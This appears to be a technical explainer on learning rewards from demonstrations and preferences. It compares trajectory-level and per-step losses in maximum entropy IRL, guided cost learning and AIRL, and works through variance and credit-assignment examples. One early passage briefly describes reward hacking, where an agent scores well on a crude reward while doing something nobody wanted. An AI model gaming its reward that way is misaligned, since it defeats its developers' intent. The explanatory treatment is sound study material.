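# Learning a reward from whole trajectories or from single state-action pairs: credit assignment, variance and the costs of decomposition

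## What it means to learn a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that produces these numbers, the reward function, defines the task. In textbook problems, a person writes this rule in advance. In reward learning, an algorithm infers it from recordings of someone doing the task well or from people's verdicts on attempts at it. This evidence mostly comes in whole attempts, but the agent needs a number for every step. Some methods score each attempt as a whole, while others score each step separately. The choice affects how much data a method needs, how noisy its estimates are, and whether the learned reward still works when the agent's surroundings change.

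### A corridor with a goal

A corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, makes a task small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in cell 1 and the goal is cell 3. A state is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, here the agent's cell and the number of steps left. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here stay or move right. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state. In this corridor they are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. Moving into cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. The task stops after two steps, so its horizon, H, is 2.

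A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, choosing each action by tossing a coin is a policy. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many methods also discount rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after the first step by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, moving right twice has a return of 0.9 instead of 1, because the reward arrives on the second step, where t = 1. The corridor example uses γ = 1 because the corridor is short.

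### Why anyone infers a reward

The corridor's reward took one sentence to write. It is harder to write one for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, the examples used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intent will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a far from trivial reward function if the robot works from camera images.

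Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, so nobody has to specify the reward by hand. It suits tasks such as walking or driving, which people do easily but find hard to specify. Copying the demonstrator's actions works on small problems, but a single mistake takes the agent to a state the demonstrations did not cover, where another mistake is more likely, and the errors compound. The known bounds on the resulting loss grow with the square of the horizon, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). An agent with a reward function can depart from the demonstrated actions and still pursue the demonstrator's goal, provided that the inferred reward is right.

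The other main input is feedback on episodes, or on pieces of them. It helps when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, as with a robot that has many joints and a non-human body. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Labelling a whole episode as a success or failure when it ends is also this kind of feedback.

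Neither whole trajectories nor single state-action pairs determine what the reward is. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any set of demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made this observation in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and proposed a way to deal with the ambiguity. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best policy. Gleave and Toyer warn about the differences that do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

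### The maximum entropy model

To choose between candidate rewards, a method needs a rule that says how likely each piece of behaviour is under each candidate. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, a demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to the exponential of its return R(τ):

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)), or written out, p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Under the maximum-entropy model, trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes still have some probability, so a single wrong turn by a human driver does not rule out an otherwise sensible reward. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average behaviour on some list of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The maximum-entropy model is the most spread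 out of these, so it adds no preference beyond what the match requires.

Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every trajectory that the dynamics allow. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The corridor has four trajectories:

| First action | Second action | Cells visited | Return | exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.475 |
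| right | stay | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| stay | right | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |
| stay | stay | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 5.718, so under this reward a demonstrator reaches the goal slightly less than half the time.

Inference runs the calculation backwards. Suppose that nobody knows the size of the reward for entering cell 3. Call it w, and suppose that a demonstrator reached the goal in nine episodes out of ten. Now Z = 3 + exp(w), and the likelihood of the ten episodes is highest where exp(w) / (3 + exp(w)) = 0.9. That gives exp(w) = 27 and w ≈ 3.3. (Had all ten episodes reached the goal, the likelihood would keep rising with w and there would be no best finite answer.)

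Every change to the candidate reward changes Z, and computing Z is most of the work. Two actions over two steps give four trajectories, but over twenty steps they give more than a million. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every trajectory by working backwards from the last step, adding up the exponentials state by state. They could do this for a network of over 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh because they had the complete map. When the dynamics are unknown or the states are continuous, methods have to estimate Z from sampled trajectories, using importance weights to correct for how they drew the samples.

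The formula also depends on deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a safe route to a reward of 1 or a shortcut that leads there half the time and otherwise to a reward of −100. Multiplying exp(R(τ)) by the transition probabilities does not solve the problem, because the resulting model treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select for a small penalty, log 2, and can therefore favour the shortcut. A later version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choice of actions, not the randomness in the environment. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic.

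### Soft value and soft advantage

The probability of a whole trajectory also splits into probabilities of single actions, and two quantities do the splitting. In a deterministic task without discounting they are:

- The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum, over every way of continuing from it, of the exponential of the return still to come.
- The soft advantage of an action is its reward plus the soft value of the state it leads to, minus the soft value of the present state.

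In the maximum entropy model, the soft advantage of an action equals its log-probability. In the corridor, with one step left, cell 2 has soft value log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31 and cell 1 has log 2 ≈ 0.69. Cell 1 at the start has log(3 + e) ≈ 1.74, which equals log Z, as Gleave and Toyer prove for any deterministic task with a fixed start. Moving right on the first step therefore has a soft advantage of 0 + 1.31 − 1.74 = −0.43, which gives a probability of 0.65. Moving right again has 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, which gives 0.73. The product of these probabilities is the 0.475 in the table, up to rounding. The first move earns no reward, but its soft advantage is well above that of staying (−1.05) because it keeps the goal within reach.

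Using soft value matters here because ordinary value, the best return that the agent can still get, gives different answers. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turn. A model that picks each action according to ordinary value splits its probability evenly between the shared turn and the lone route, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third, because the soft value behind the shared turn is higher by log 2 to account for the two routes there. On 7,403 withheld taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the most likely route under the maximum entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The gain is small but statistically significant. The action-by-action model went wrong because of the value it used, since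 choosing one action at a time is harmless if the value counts every continuation.

### Label, reward and loss

Many recent methods train a discriminator instead of maximising the likelihood directly. A discriminator is a classifier that takes a piece of behaviour and returns the probability that it came from the demonstrator rather than the learning agent. The best possible discriminator returns p / (p + q), where p is the probability of that behaviour under the demonstrator and q is its probability under the agent. Since q is available, a method can solve for p and derive a reward from it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed this for whole trajectories in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*.

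The phrase "per-step reward learning" can refer to any of three separate decisions in such a method, and papers do not always specify which.

A label is the evidence that a person or a checking program supplies. An episode label covers a whole attempt ("it reached the goal"), and a step label covers a single action. A demonstration in effect carries an episode label, because all of it came from the demonstrator. A label on a short clip falls between an episode label and a step label. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons are considerably more useful.

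The reward can be a single score for the whole episode, with no parts, like a mark for a finished essay. It can also be a sum of terms r(s, a), one for the state-action pair at each step, as in the corridor.

Training minimizes a number called the loss. A trajectory-level loss has one term per episode. Under the maximum entropy model, the term for a demonstration τ is −log p(τ) = log Z − R(τ). A per-step loss has one term for each state-action pair, such as a discriminator's error on that pair alone.

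These decisions are largely independent. Christiano and colleagues fit a reward that is a sum of per-step terms, but they have no per-step labels and no per-step loss. Their model sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip, and the loss compares this single probability with the person's answer. For the corridor's best trajectory against one that never leaves cell 1, the probability is e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73. Finn and colleagues do much the same with demonstrations: their cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) is a sum over steps, and their discriminator receives the whole trajectory.

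A survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares that trajectory-level loss with the one in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method from 2017. AIRL uses the same demonstrations and also learns a function of state and action. The only difference is that its loss applies to single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, with each pair taking the label of the demonstration it comes from. Yu and colleagues attribute this change to the high variance of optimising over trajectories.

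### Credit assignment and sparsity

A trajectory-level loss depends on the per-step terms only through their sum. Suppose we change the corridor's reward so that an agent that moves right on the first step gains an extra half point, then loses it on the second step whatever it does. The four returns, Z and the four probabilities all stay the same, so no number of episode labels can distinguish the two rewards. This is a small case of potential shaping, which alters per-step rewards without altering the best policy. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a paper on learning from sparse rewards, starts from the same difficulty. Many step-by-step explanations fit one episode's outcome, which makes it hard to tell useful actions from coincidences.

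Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result. The problem goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey gives the example of a task in which the first action alone decides whether the agent succeeds. After a correct first action, every later action is optimal but deserves no credit. An agent can therefore act optimally without having solved the credit assignment problem.

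The problem is worse when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero for nearly every state-action pair. If the corridor is lengthened to eleven cells and the episode to ten steps, only one of the 1,024 possible trajectories has a return above zero. An agent that chooses each action by a coin toss will usually go through hundreds of episodes before it receives a reward. Yu and colleagues note that any reward given only for reaching a stated goal has the same problem, and mention distance to the goal as a common substitute.

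Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish sparse rewards from delayed ones, which the literature often conflates. When a reward is delayed, actions may affect the outcome all the time but the effect shows up late, whereas when it is sparse, most actions don't affect the outcome. Learning from a delayed reward therefore requires a method that carries credit back over many steps, while learning from a sparse one first requires enough episodes in which something happened.

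## Estimating a reward from whole trajectories, and why the estimate is noisy

Ziebart and colleagues computed Z exactly for their road map. A robot arm moves through continuous states and its dynamics are unknown in advance, so a method has to estimate Z from episodes the robot performs, and the estimate's accuracy depends on which episodes those are.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, minimise the maximum entropy loss over the demonstrations. In terms of rewards instead of costs, it is

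loss = log Z − (average return of the demonstrations).

The second term is easy to compute. For the first, they run a sampling policy that produces each trajectory τ with a known probability q(τ), and they use

Z ≈ average over the sampled trajectories of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

The ratio is an importance weight, up to a constant factor. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for uneven sampling by giving more weight to trajectories that the policy rarely produces.

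In the three-cell corridor, an agent that tosses a coin for each action produces each of the four trajectories with probability 1/4. The trajectory that reaches the goal has weight 4e ≈ 10.87, and the other three have weight 4. Their average is 5.718, which is the right Z, but a single sample gives an estimate of either 4 or 10.87. If the sampling policy instead follows the maximum entropy probabilities, 0.475 for the goal trajectory and 0.175 for each of the others, every weight equals Z and one sample is enough. The ideal sampling policy therefore produces trajectories in proportion to exp(R(τ)), which makes it the maximum entropy policy for the current reward. That policy isn't available at the start, but reinforcement learning can move the sampling policy towards it.

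Guided cost learning therefore trains the reward and the policy together:

1. Start with a sampling policy, either random or fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run it for a few episodes and add them to a pool of samples.
3. Improve the reward by following the gradient of the loss, with Z estimated from the pool.
4. Improve the policy under the new reward, without letting it change too much.
5. Go back to step 2.

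The gradient in step 3 raises the return of the demonstrations and lowers the return of each sampled trajectory in proportion to its share of the total weight. In the corridor, where the only unknown is the reward w for reaching the goal, the slope is the weighted success rate of the samples minus the demonstrator's success rate. The reward stops changing when the two rates are equal.

Earlier methods usually solved a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, which is impractical on a real robot. Two methods avoided this by sampling from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with both on three simulated tasks, the hardest of which was pushing a peg into a hole with a seven-jointed arm. Giving those two methods more samples generally did not improve their results, because the new samples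 came from the same poorly chosen distributions.

### What keeps the estimate from collapsing

The formula for Z is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. In the longer corridor, with eleven cells and ten steps, one trajectory in 1,024 reaches the goal. If the demonstrator succeeds nine times in ten, the best-fitting reward has exp(w) = 9,207, and Z is 10,230. Suppose a coin-tossing policy supplies 100 sample trajectories. About 91% of the time, none of them reaches the goal, and the estimate of Z is 1,024, a tenth of the true value. When exactly one does, the estimate is about 95,000, more than nine times the true value.

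Batches without a success also break the training, because their estimate of Z does not depend on w. Raising w still raises the return of the demonstrations, so the loss falls without limit. Finn and colleagues met the same problem with small batches of samples, where the objective frequently became unbounded. They addressed it by adding the demonstrations to the sample set, so that any reward that raises the demonstrations' return also raises the estimate of Z.

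The method needed several other precautions. The demonstrations come from an unknown distribution, so the method fits a Gaussian to them and uses the Gaussian's density in the weights. The pool contains episodes from many versions of the policy, so each episode's weight is based on its average density under all of them. An entropy term in the policy's objective stops the policy from settling on one best trajectory, which would leave the rest of the sum unsampled. The limit on how fast the policy changes keeps the policy from overfitting to a poor early reward.

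A test on a simulated point mass showed that the importance weights and the entropy term both matter. The researchers generated 40 demonstrations from four known distributions and measured how far the recovered distribution lay from the true one by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence summed over 100 steps was 231 when the weights used the demonstrations' true densities and 273 when they used estimated densities, so the Gaussian approximation added little error. Without importance weights, the method found roughly the right average trajectory but greatly overestimated the spread around it. Without the entropy term, it found a similar average with no spread at all. Some earlier papers had recommended dropping the weights, and this test is evidence against doing so.

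The method also worked on a real robot, a PR2. A person guided its arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks: placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. (When the researchers tried to write a cost function for the plate by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked one.)

| Task | Fixed sampling distribution | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
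|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

In the pouring task, the policy trained alongside the reward got an average of 84.7% of the 15 almonds into the target cup, while a new policy trained on the same finished reward got only 34%. The averages cover only two cup positions, but the drop is still large. Finn and colleagues attribute it to rewards that explain the demonstrations only locally, near the trajectories that the sampling policy produced.

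The likelihood depends only on returns, so it could not determine the reward of each step, which here came from a neural network with up to 16,000 parameters. The researchers added two penalties on individual steps. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other penalises a demonstration whose cost rises by more than a fixed margin between consecutive steps, on the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal. When they removed the smoothness penalty, the simulated arm could no longer insert the peg. Part of the credit assignment therefore came from assumptions about what a sensible reward looks like. These assumptions suit tasks with a goal to reach better than tasks such as keeping a steady rhythm.

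### The same method as a classifier

Later in 2016, in their paper on generative adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a particular kind of discriminator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator trains against a generator, the model that produces the samples. Here the generator is the sampling policy. The discriminator has the form

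D(τ) = (exp f(τ) / Z) / (exp f(τ) / Z + q(τ)),

where f(τ) is the return of the whole trajectory under the learned reward and Z is simply a number that training adjusts. This is the best possible discriminator, p / (p + q), with the maximum entropy model in place of the unknown p. Its logit, the logarithm of D / (1 − D), is f(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

In the three-cell corridor with the coin-tossing policy, the trajectory that reaches the goal has a right output of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25) = 0.655. Its logit is 0.643. Adding log q = −1.386 and log Z = 1.744 gives 1, the return of that trajectory. The same sum is 0 for any other trajectory.

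The equivalence rests on three facts about the losses:

1. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives a simple condition: D must average 1/2 over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Written out, the condition is that Z equals the mixture's average of exp f(τ) / (½ exp f(τ) / Z + ½ q(τ)). This is the estimate from guided cost learning with demonstrations mixed in, and with the current model standing in for the demonstrator's density.
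2. At that Z, the discriminator's loss and the maximum entropy loss have the same gradient with respect to the reward. Each equals the mixture's average of 2D(τ) times the gradient of f(τ), minus the demonstrations' average of the gradient of f(τ). Twice the discriminator's output therefore serves as the importance weight.
3. The policy's loss is the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own trajectories. Substituting the formula for D turns this into log Z, minus the expected return, minus the policy's entropy. Since log Z is constant while the policy trains, the policy maximises return plus entropy, exactly as in guided cost learning.

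The second fact holds only if we treat the mixture's density as fixed when differentiating, as is normal with importance weights. The method also requires computing q(τ), which is not possible for most image generators but is possible for a policy in a deterministic environment, where q(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities.

Because the formula includes q(τ), the learned part, exp f(τ) / Z, always has the same target, the demonstrator's distribution, whereas the output of an ordinary discriminator has to change whenever the generator changes. Finn and colleagues suggest that this fixed target could make training considerably more stable, but their paper is a derivation and contains no experiments.

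Gleave and Toyer call this version GAN-GCL and report that it performs poorly in practice. They say that discriminating between entire trajectories can complicate training, but don't elaborate. Two difficulties follow from the formulas, and both get worse as episodes get longer.

### Small mismatches multiply

In a deterministic environment, the ratio of two policies' probabilities for the same trajectory is a product, with one factor for each step.

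In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) give an example where the consequences can be calculated exactly. They study off-policy evaluation, which uses episodes produced by one policy (the data policy) to estimate how much reward another (the target policy) would earn. The agent moves around a ring with an odd number of cells, going one cell left or right at each step. Suppose the data policy moves right with probability 0.4 and the target policy with probability 0.6. Each step right then multiplies the trajectory's weight by 0.6/0.4 = 3/2, and each step left multiplies it by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

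Under the data policy, the factor for one step averages 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, and its square averages 0.4 × 9/4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 7/6. Because the steps are independent, the whole weight also averages 1 and its square averages (7/6)^H, so the weight's variance is (7/6)^H − 1.

| Steps (H) | Variance of the weight | Weight of a typical trajectory | Trajectories needed to estimate the average weight to within 10% (one standard error) |
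|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.44 | 370 |
| 50 | 2,200 | 0.017 | 220,000 |
| 100 | 5 million | 0.0003 | 500 million |

The average weight is 1 in every row, but at 100 steps a typical trajectory has 40 moves to the right and a weight of 0.0003. Trajectories with 60 moves to the right have weights above 3,000, but the data policy makes 60 or more such moves in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. A thousand episodes will probably include none of these trajectories, and the estimate will then be far too low, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories is a common way to steady such estimates, but Liu and colleagues show that the error still grows exponentially with the horizon.

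Yet the two policies are mirror images of each other, and in the long run both visit every cell equally often. At any horizon, the ratio of their state visits is 1, and the ratio for a state-action pair is 3/2 or 2/3, with a variance of 1/6. To estimate average reward per step, we only need to know how often the target policy visits each pair, not the order of the visits. We can therefore weight single pairs by these ratios, and the variance of the weights no longer grows exponentially with the horizon.

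The ratio of state visits is usually unknown. Symmetry gives it on the ring, but in general an algorithm has to learn it from the data. Liu and colleagues do this by looking for a ratio consistent with how states follow one another under the target policy. A review by Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, gives error rates for problems with finitely many states and actions. With n episodes, the squared error of trajectory weighting scales as exp(H)/n. Estimators built on state visits reduce this to H³/n, or H²/n for the best of them. These rates require data that covers every state the target policy visits, with bounded ratios. When the number of states is very large, no method can always avoid error that grows exponentially with H without further assumptions.

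### When per-step weights are worse

It would be natural to conclude that shorter products always give steadier estimates. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, disprove this with examples only two steps long. They compare three ways of weighting:

- Trajectory weights multiply the whole return by the product of all the ratios.
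- Per-decision weights multiply each reward by the product of the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward.
- Stationary weights multiply each reward by the ratio of visits to that state-action pair at that step.

In one example, the data policy chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ with equal probability at both steps. The target policy chooses a₁ with probability 0.6. Each choice of a₂ earns a reward of 1 and each choice of a₁ earns nothing. All three methods give the right answer on average, 0.8, but their variances run in the opposite order to what the ring suggests:

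| Weights | Variance from step 1 | Variance from step 2 | Contribution of the covariance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.1728 | 0.1728 | −0.1152 | 0.2304 |
| Per-decision | 0.16 | 0.1728 | −0.064 | 0.2688 |
| Stationary | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |

The stationary weights make each step's term less variable, but they increase the covariance between the two terms, which measures whether they tend to be high or low together. The episode with two rewards is less likely under the target policy, so its trajectory weight is only 0.64. That small weight scales down the highest return and narrows the spread of the estimates. Stationary weights treat each step separately, so this compensation disappears. The example already uses the exact ratios, so better estimates of them would not help.

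Neither the intuitive ranking nor any other holds in every case. In a second example, the variances are 0.12 for trajectory weights, 0.2448 for per-decision weights and 0.2 for stationary weights. In a third, they are 0.5424, 0.4528 and 0.52, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also prove conditions under which the intuition holds. Per-decision weights are at least as good as trajectory weights when a trajectory's weight and its weighted rewards rise together, which is likely if the target policy favours high-reward trajectories. For long horizons, they show under standard assumptions that the variance of trajectory weighting grows exponentially, while that of stationary weighting grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the ratios are bounded. The variance of per-decision weighting can still grow exponentially unless rewards shrink or are discounted fast enough. The ring example is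 therefore a better guide to long episodes than the counterexamples, which concern short ones.

Even so, the variance with stationary weights sometimes has to grow with the square of the horizon. In another of their constructions, the first action sends the agent down one of two chains of states, and only one chain gives a reward at every step. The data policy picks a chain by coin toss, and the target policy always takes the rewarded one. Every pair on that chain has a weight of 2, so the estimate from one episode is either zero or twice the true value. A longer episode doesn't change this, because the extra steps add no information about the first choice.

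### How much of this applies to reward learning

Guided cost learning trains its sampling policy towards the target, so it need not do as badly as the table for the ring would suggest for a fixed sampling policy. If the sampling policy matched the target, all the weights would be equal at any horizon. In off-policy evaluation, the data policy and the target policy are both given, so their mismatch never shrinks.

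In the ring example, if the sampling policy moves right with probability 0.49 and the target with probability 0.51, the variance of the weight at 100 steps falls from five million to 0.17. At 1,000 steps, the same mismatch gives a variance of about 4. In general, when the two probabilities are ½ − δ and ½ + δ, the variance is roughly exp(16δ²H) − 1. For the variance to stay constant, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√H, so if episodes are a hundred times longer, the sampling policy has to be ten times closer to the target. Every update to the reward also changes the target, and the limit on policy changes slows the sampling policy's approach to it.

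Adding demonstrations to the samples limits the weights in a different way. The denominator of the weight becomes ½ exp f(τ) / Z + ½ q(τ), which is at least as large as its first term, so no weight can exceed 2Z, however rarely the policy produces the trajectory. If the model of the demonstrator is right, the weights average Z. Because they are also non-negative and never exceed 2Z, their variance is at most Z². This bound does not depend on the horizon.

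In the ten-step corridor, drawing half the samples from the demonstrator instead of all of them from a coin-tossing policy reduces the variance of the weights from about 830 times Z² to 0.8 times Z². When the coin-tossing policy supplies all the samples, the weights are 1,024 for a failure and 9.4 million for a success. When the demonstrator supplies half, they are about 1,900 and 20,400.

This protection relies on the probability density of the demonstrations, which is unknown. Finn and colleagues approximated it with a fitted Gaussian, and the discriminator version uses the current reward model. An error in either approximation biases the estimate. The estimate of Z also leaves out any high-return trajectory that is absent from both the demonstrations and the policy's samples, so the learned reward can be too high for that trajectory without any penalty.

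So the off-policy result shows that the accuracy of a trajectory-level estimate depends on how well the sampling policy matches the target, and that the match must be closer as episodes lengthen. It does not prove that guided cost learning has exponential variance. The counterexamples apply even less directly, because they concern the average of a return, while reward learning averages the gradient of a return. Their most striking case also depends on a target policy that avoids reward, whereas the target in the maximum entropy model gives higher probability to trajectories with more reward.

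### A classifier with nothing left to learn

Capping the weights causes a problem when the policy and the demonstrator behave differently. Suppose the discriminator can tell their episodes apart perfectly, with D = 1 for every demonstration and D = 0 for every sample. The weights 2D are then 2 for demonstrations and 0 for samples, so the mixture's weighted average of the gradient of f becomes the plain average over the demonstrations. The loss subtracts that same plain average from the weighted one, so the two cancel. The estimate is no longer noisy, but it also contains no information, and the reward stops changing.

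This condition, known as saturation, is easy to reach with long episodes, because the logit is a sum over steps. Suppose that each step of a demonstration adds 0.1 to the logit. For a demonstration, the size of the loss's slope with respect to the logit is 1 − D, and it shrinks quickly:

| Steps | Logit | D | 1 − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
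| 1,000 | 100 | 1, to 43 decimal places | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

A gap of 0.1 is not large. On the ring with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the best possible discriminator has an average gap of about 0.081 per step, so its logit would be about 81 over 1,000 steps. The same gap explains the tiny typical weights in the ring table, since exp(−0.081 × 100) is about 0.0003. The same mismatch therefore causes high variance when the weights come from the policy's samples alone, and saturation when a discriminator is trained on both kinds of episode.

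Saturation is worst for the steps on which the reward does not yet distinguish demonstrations from other trajectories. Suppose it does so on only 100 of the 1,000 steps. The logit is already 10 and the classifier is almost never wrong, so the loss provides almost no gradient for improving the reward on the other 900. The difference it has found may also be irrelevant to the task. In the robot experiments, Finn and colleagues observed that camera images differed dramatically between the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, particularly when a person had guided the arm by hand. They tried to learn a cost directly from pixels but failed, which they attributed to the problem being too underdetermined. A classifier of whole episodes could separate the two groups by such visual differences and learn nothing about pouring.

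The policy can keep improving after the reward has stopped changing. In the original form of GAN training, the generator also gets very little signal once its samples are easy to recognise. The policy's loss in the version by Finn and colleagues avoids this because log D − log(1 − D) is the logit, which does not flatten out. If the reward roughly captures the task, the policy's episodes come to resemble the demonstrations, the logits shrink and the discriminator starts to learn again. If the reward depends on an irrelevant cue, the policy will optimise for that cue, or make no progress if its actions cannot affect it.

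Either way, the reward learns mainly when the two kinds of episode are hard to tell apart, which happens less often as the horizon grows. A classifier of single state-action pairs would reduce this problem. With the same gap of 0.1, its output on a demonstrated pair would be 0.525, whether the episode lasted ten steps or a thousand.

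## Scoring single state-action pairs instead

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a classifier. Their method, AIRL, takes the discriminator of Finn and colleagues and applies it to one pair at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here f(s, a) is the learned score of the pair, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The product of action probabilities over the whole episode no longer appears. Neither does Z, because f can shift by whatever amount the normalisation requires. Fu and colleagues also give f more structure for rewards that must work in a changed environment, but the plain form is enough to show the effect of scoring single pairs.

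### One round of training

AIRL repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and split them into state-action pairs.
2. Label each pair by its origin: 1 for the demonstrations, 0 for the policy.
3. Adjust f so that D predicts the labels. The policy stays fixed during this step, and its probabilities π(a|s) enter the formula as known numbers.
4. Give every pair that the policy visited the reward log D − log(1 − D).
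5. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 1.

The reward in step 4 simplifies. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), D and 1 − D have the same denominator, and it cancels:

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = log(exp f(s, a) / π(a|s)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Over an episode, these rewards sum to the return under f plus a bonus of −log π for each action, which is larger for actions the policy was unlikely to choose. The average of that bonus is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises return plus entropy, as in guided cost learning. Because that objective was already a sum over steps, splitting the episode into pairs changes how f is trained but not the policy's objective.

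In the three-cell corridor, suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model and the agent chooses between moving right and staying with equal probability. Both start in cell 1, where the demonstrator moves right with probability 0.65 and the agent with probability 0.5. The best discriminator returns 0.65 / 1.15 = 0.57 for moving right and 0.35 / 0.85 = 0.41 for staying. The agent's rewards are log(0.65 / 0.5) = 0.26 and log(0.35 / 0.5) = −0.36, so it learns something from its first move, although the task gives no reward until the goal. Once the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere and f equals the soft advantage.

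Before AIRL, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced another method that classifies pairs, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier with no π term. Training a policy against it brings the policy's state-action marginal, or how often it visits each pair, closer to the demonstrator's. When the two match, the classifier returns 0.5 for every pair and, as Fu and colleagues point out, is useless as a reward. AIRL's discriminator also returns 0.5 at that point, but f still contains the demonstrator's log-probabilities because π is a separate term, so AIRL produces a reward function as well as a policy.

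The plain form is still in use. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn controllers for chemical and biological reactors from operating records. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses it as the baseline to improve on.

### What one demonstration teaches

The difference for credit assignment shows up in the gradient. Under the trajectory-level loss, the logit contains the sum of f over all steps, so the slope of 1 − D applies to all of them together, and a demonstration contributes

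−(1 − D(τ)) × [∇f(s₁, a₁) + ∇f(s₂, a₂) + … + ∇f(s_H, a_H)].

Under the per-step loss, it contributes

−[(1 − D(s₁, a₁)) ∇f(s₁, a₁) + … + (1 − D(s_H, a_H)) ∇f(s_H, a_H)].

Both expressions push f up on every pair in the demonstration. The trajectory-level version gives every step in a trajectory the same weight, 1 − D(τ), while the per-step version gives each step its own weight, 1 − D(s, a). Both expressions push f down on the policy's samples, with weights D(τ) and D(s, a) respectively.

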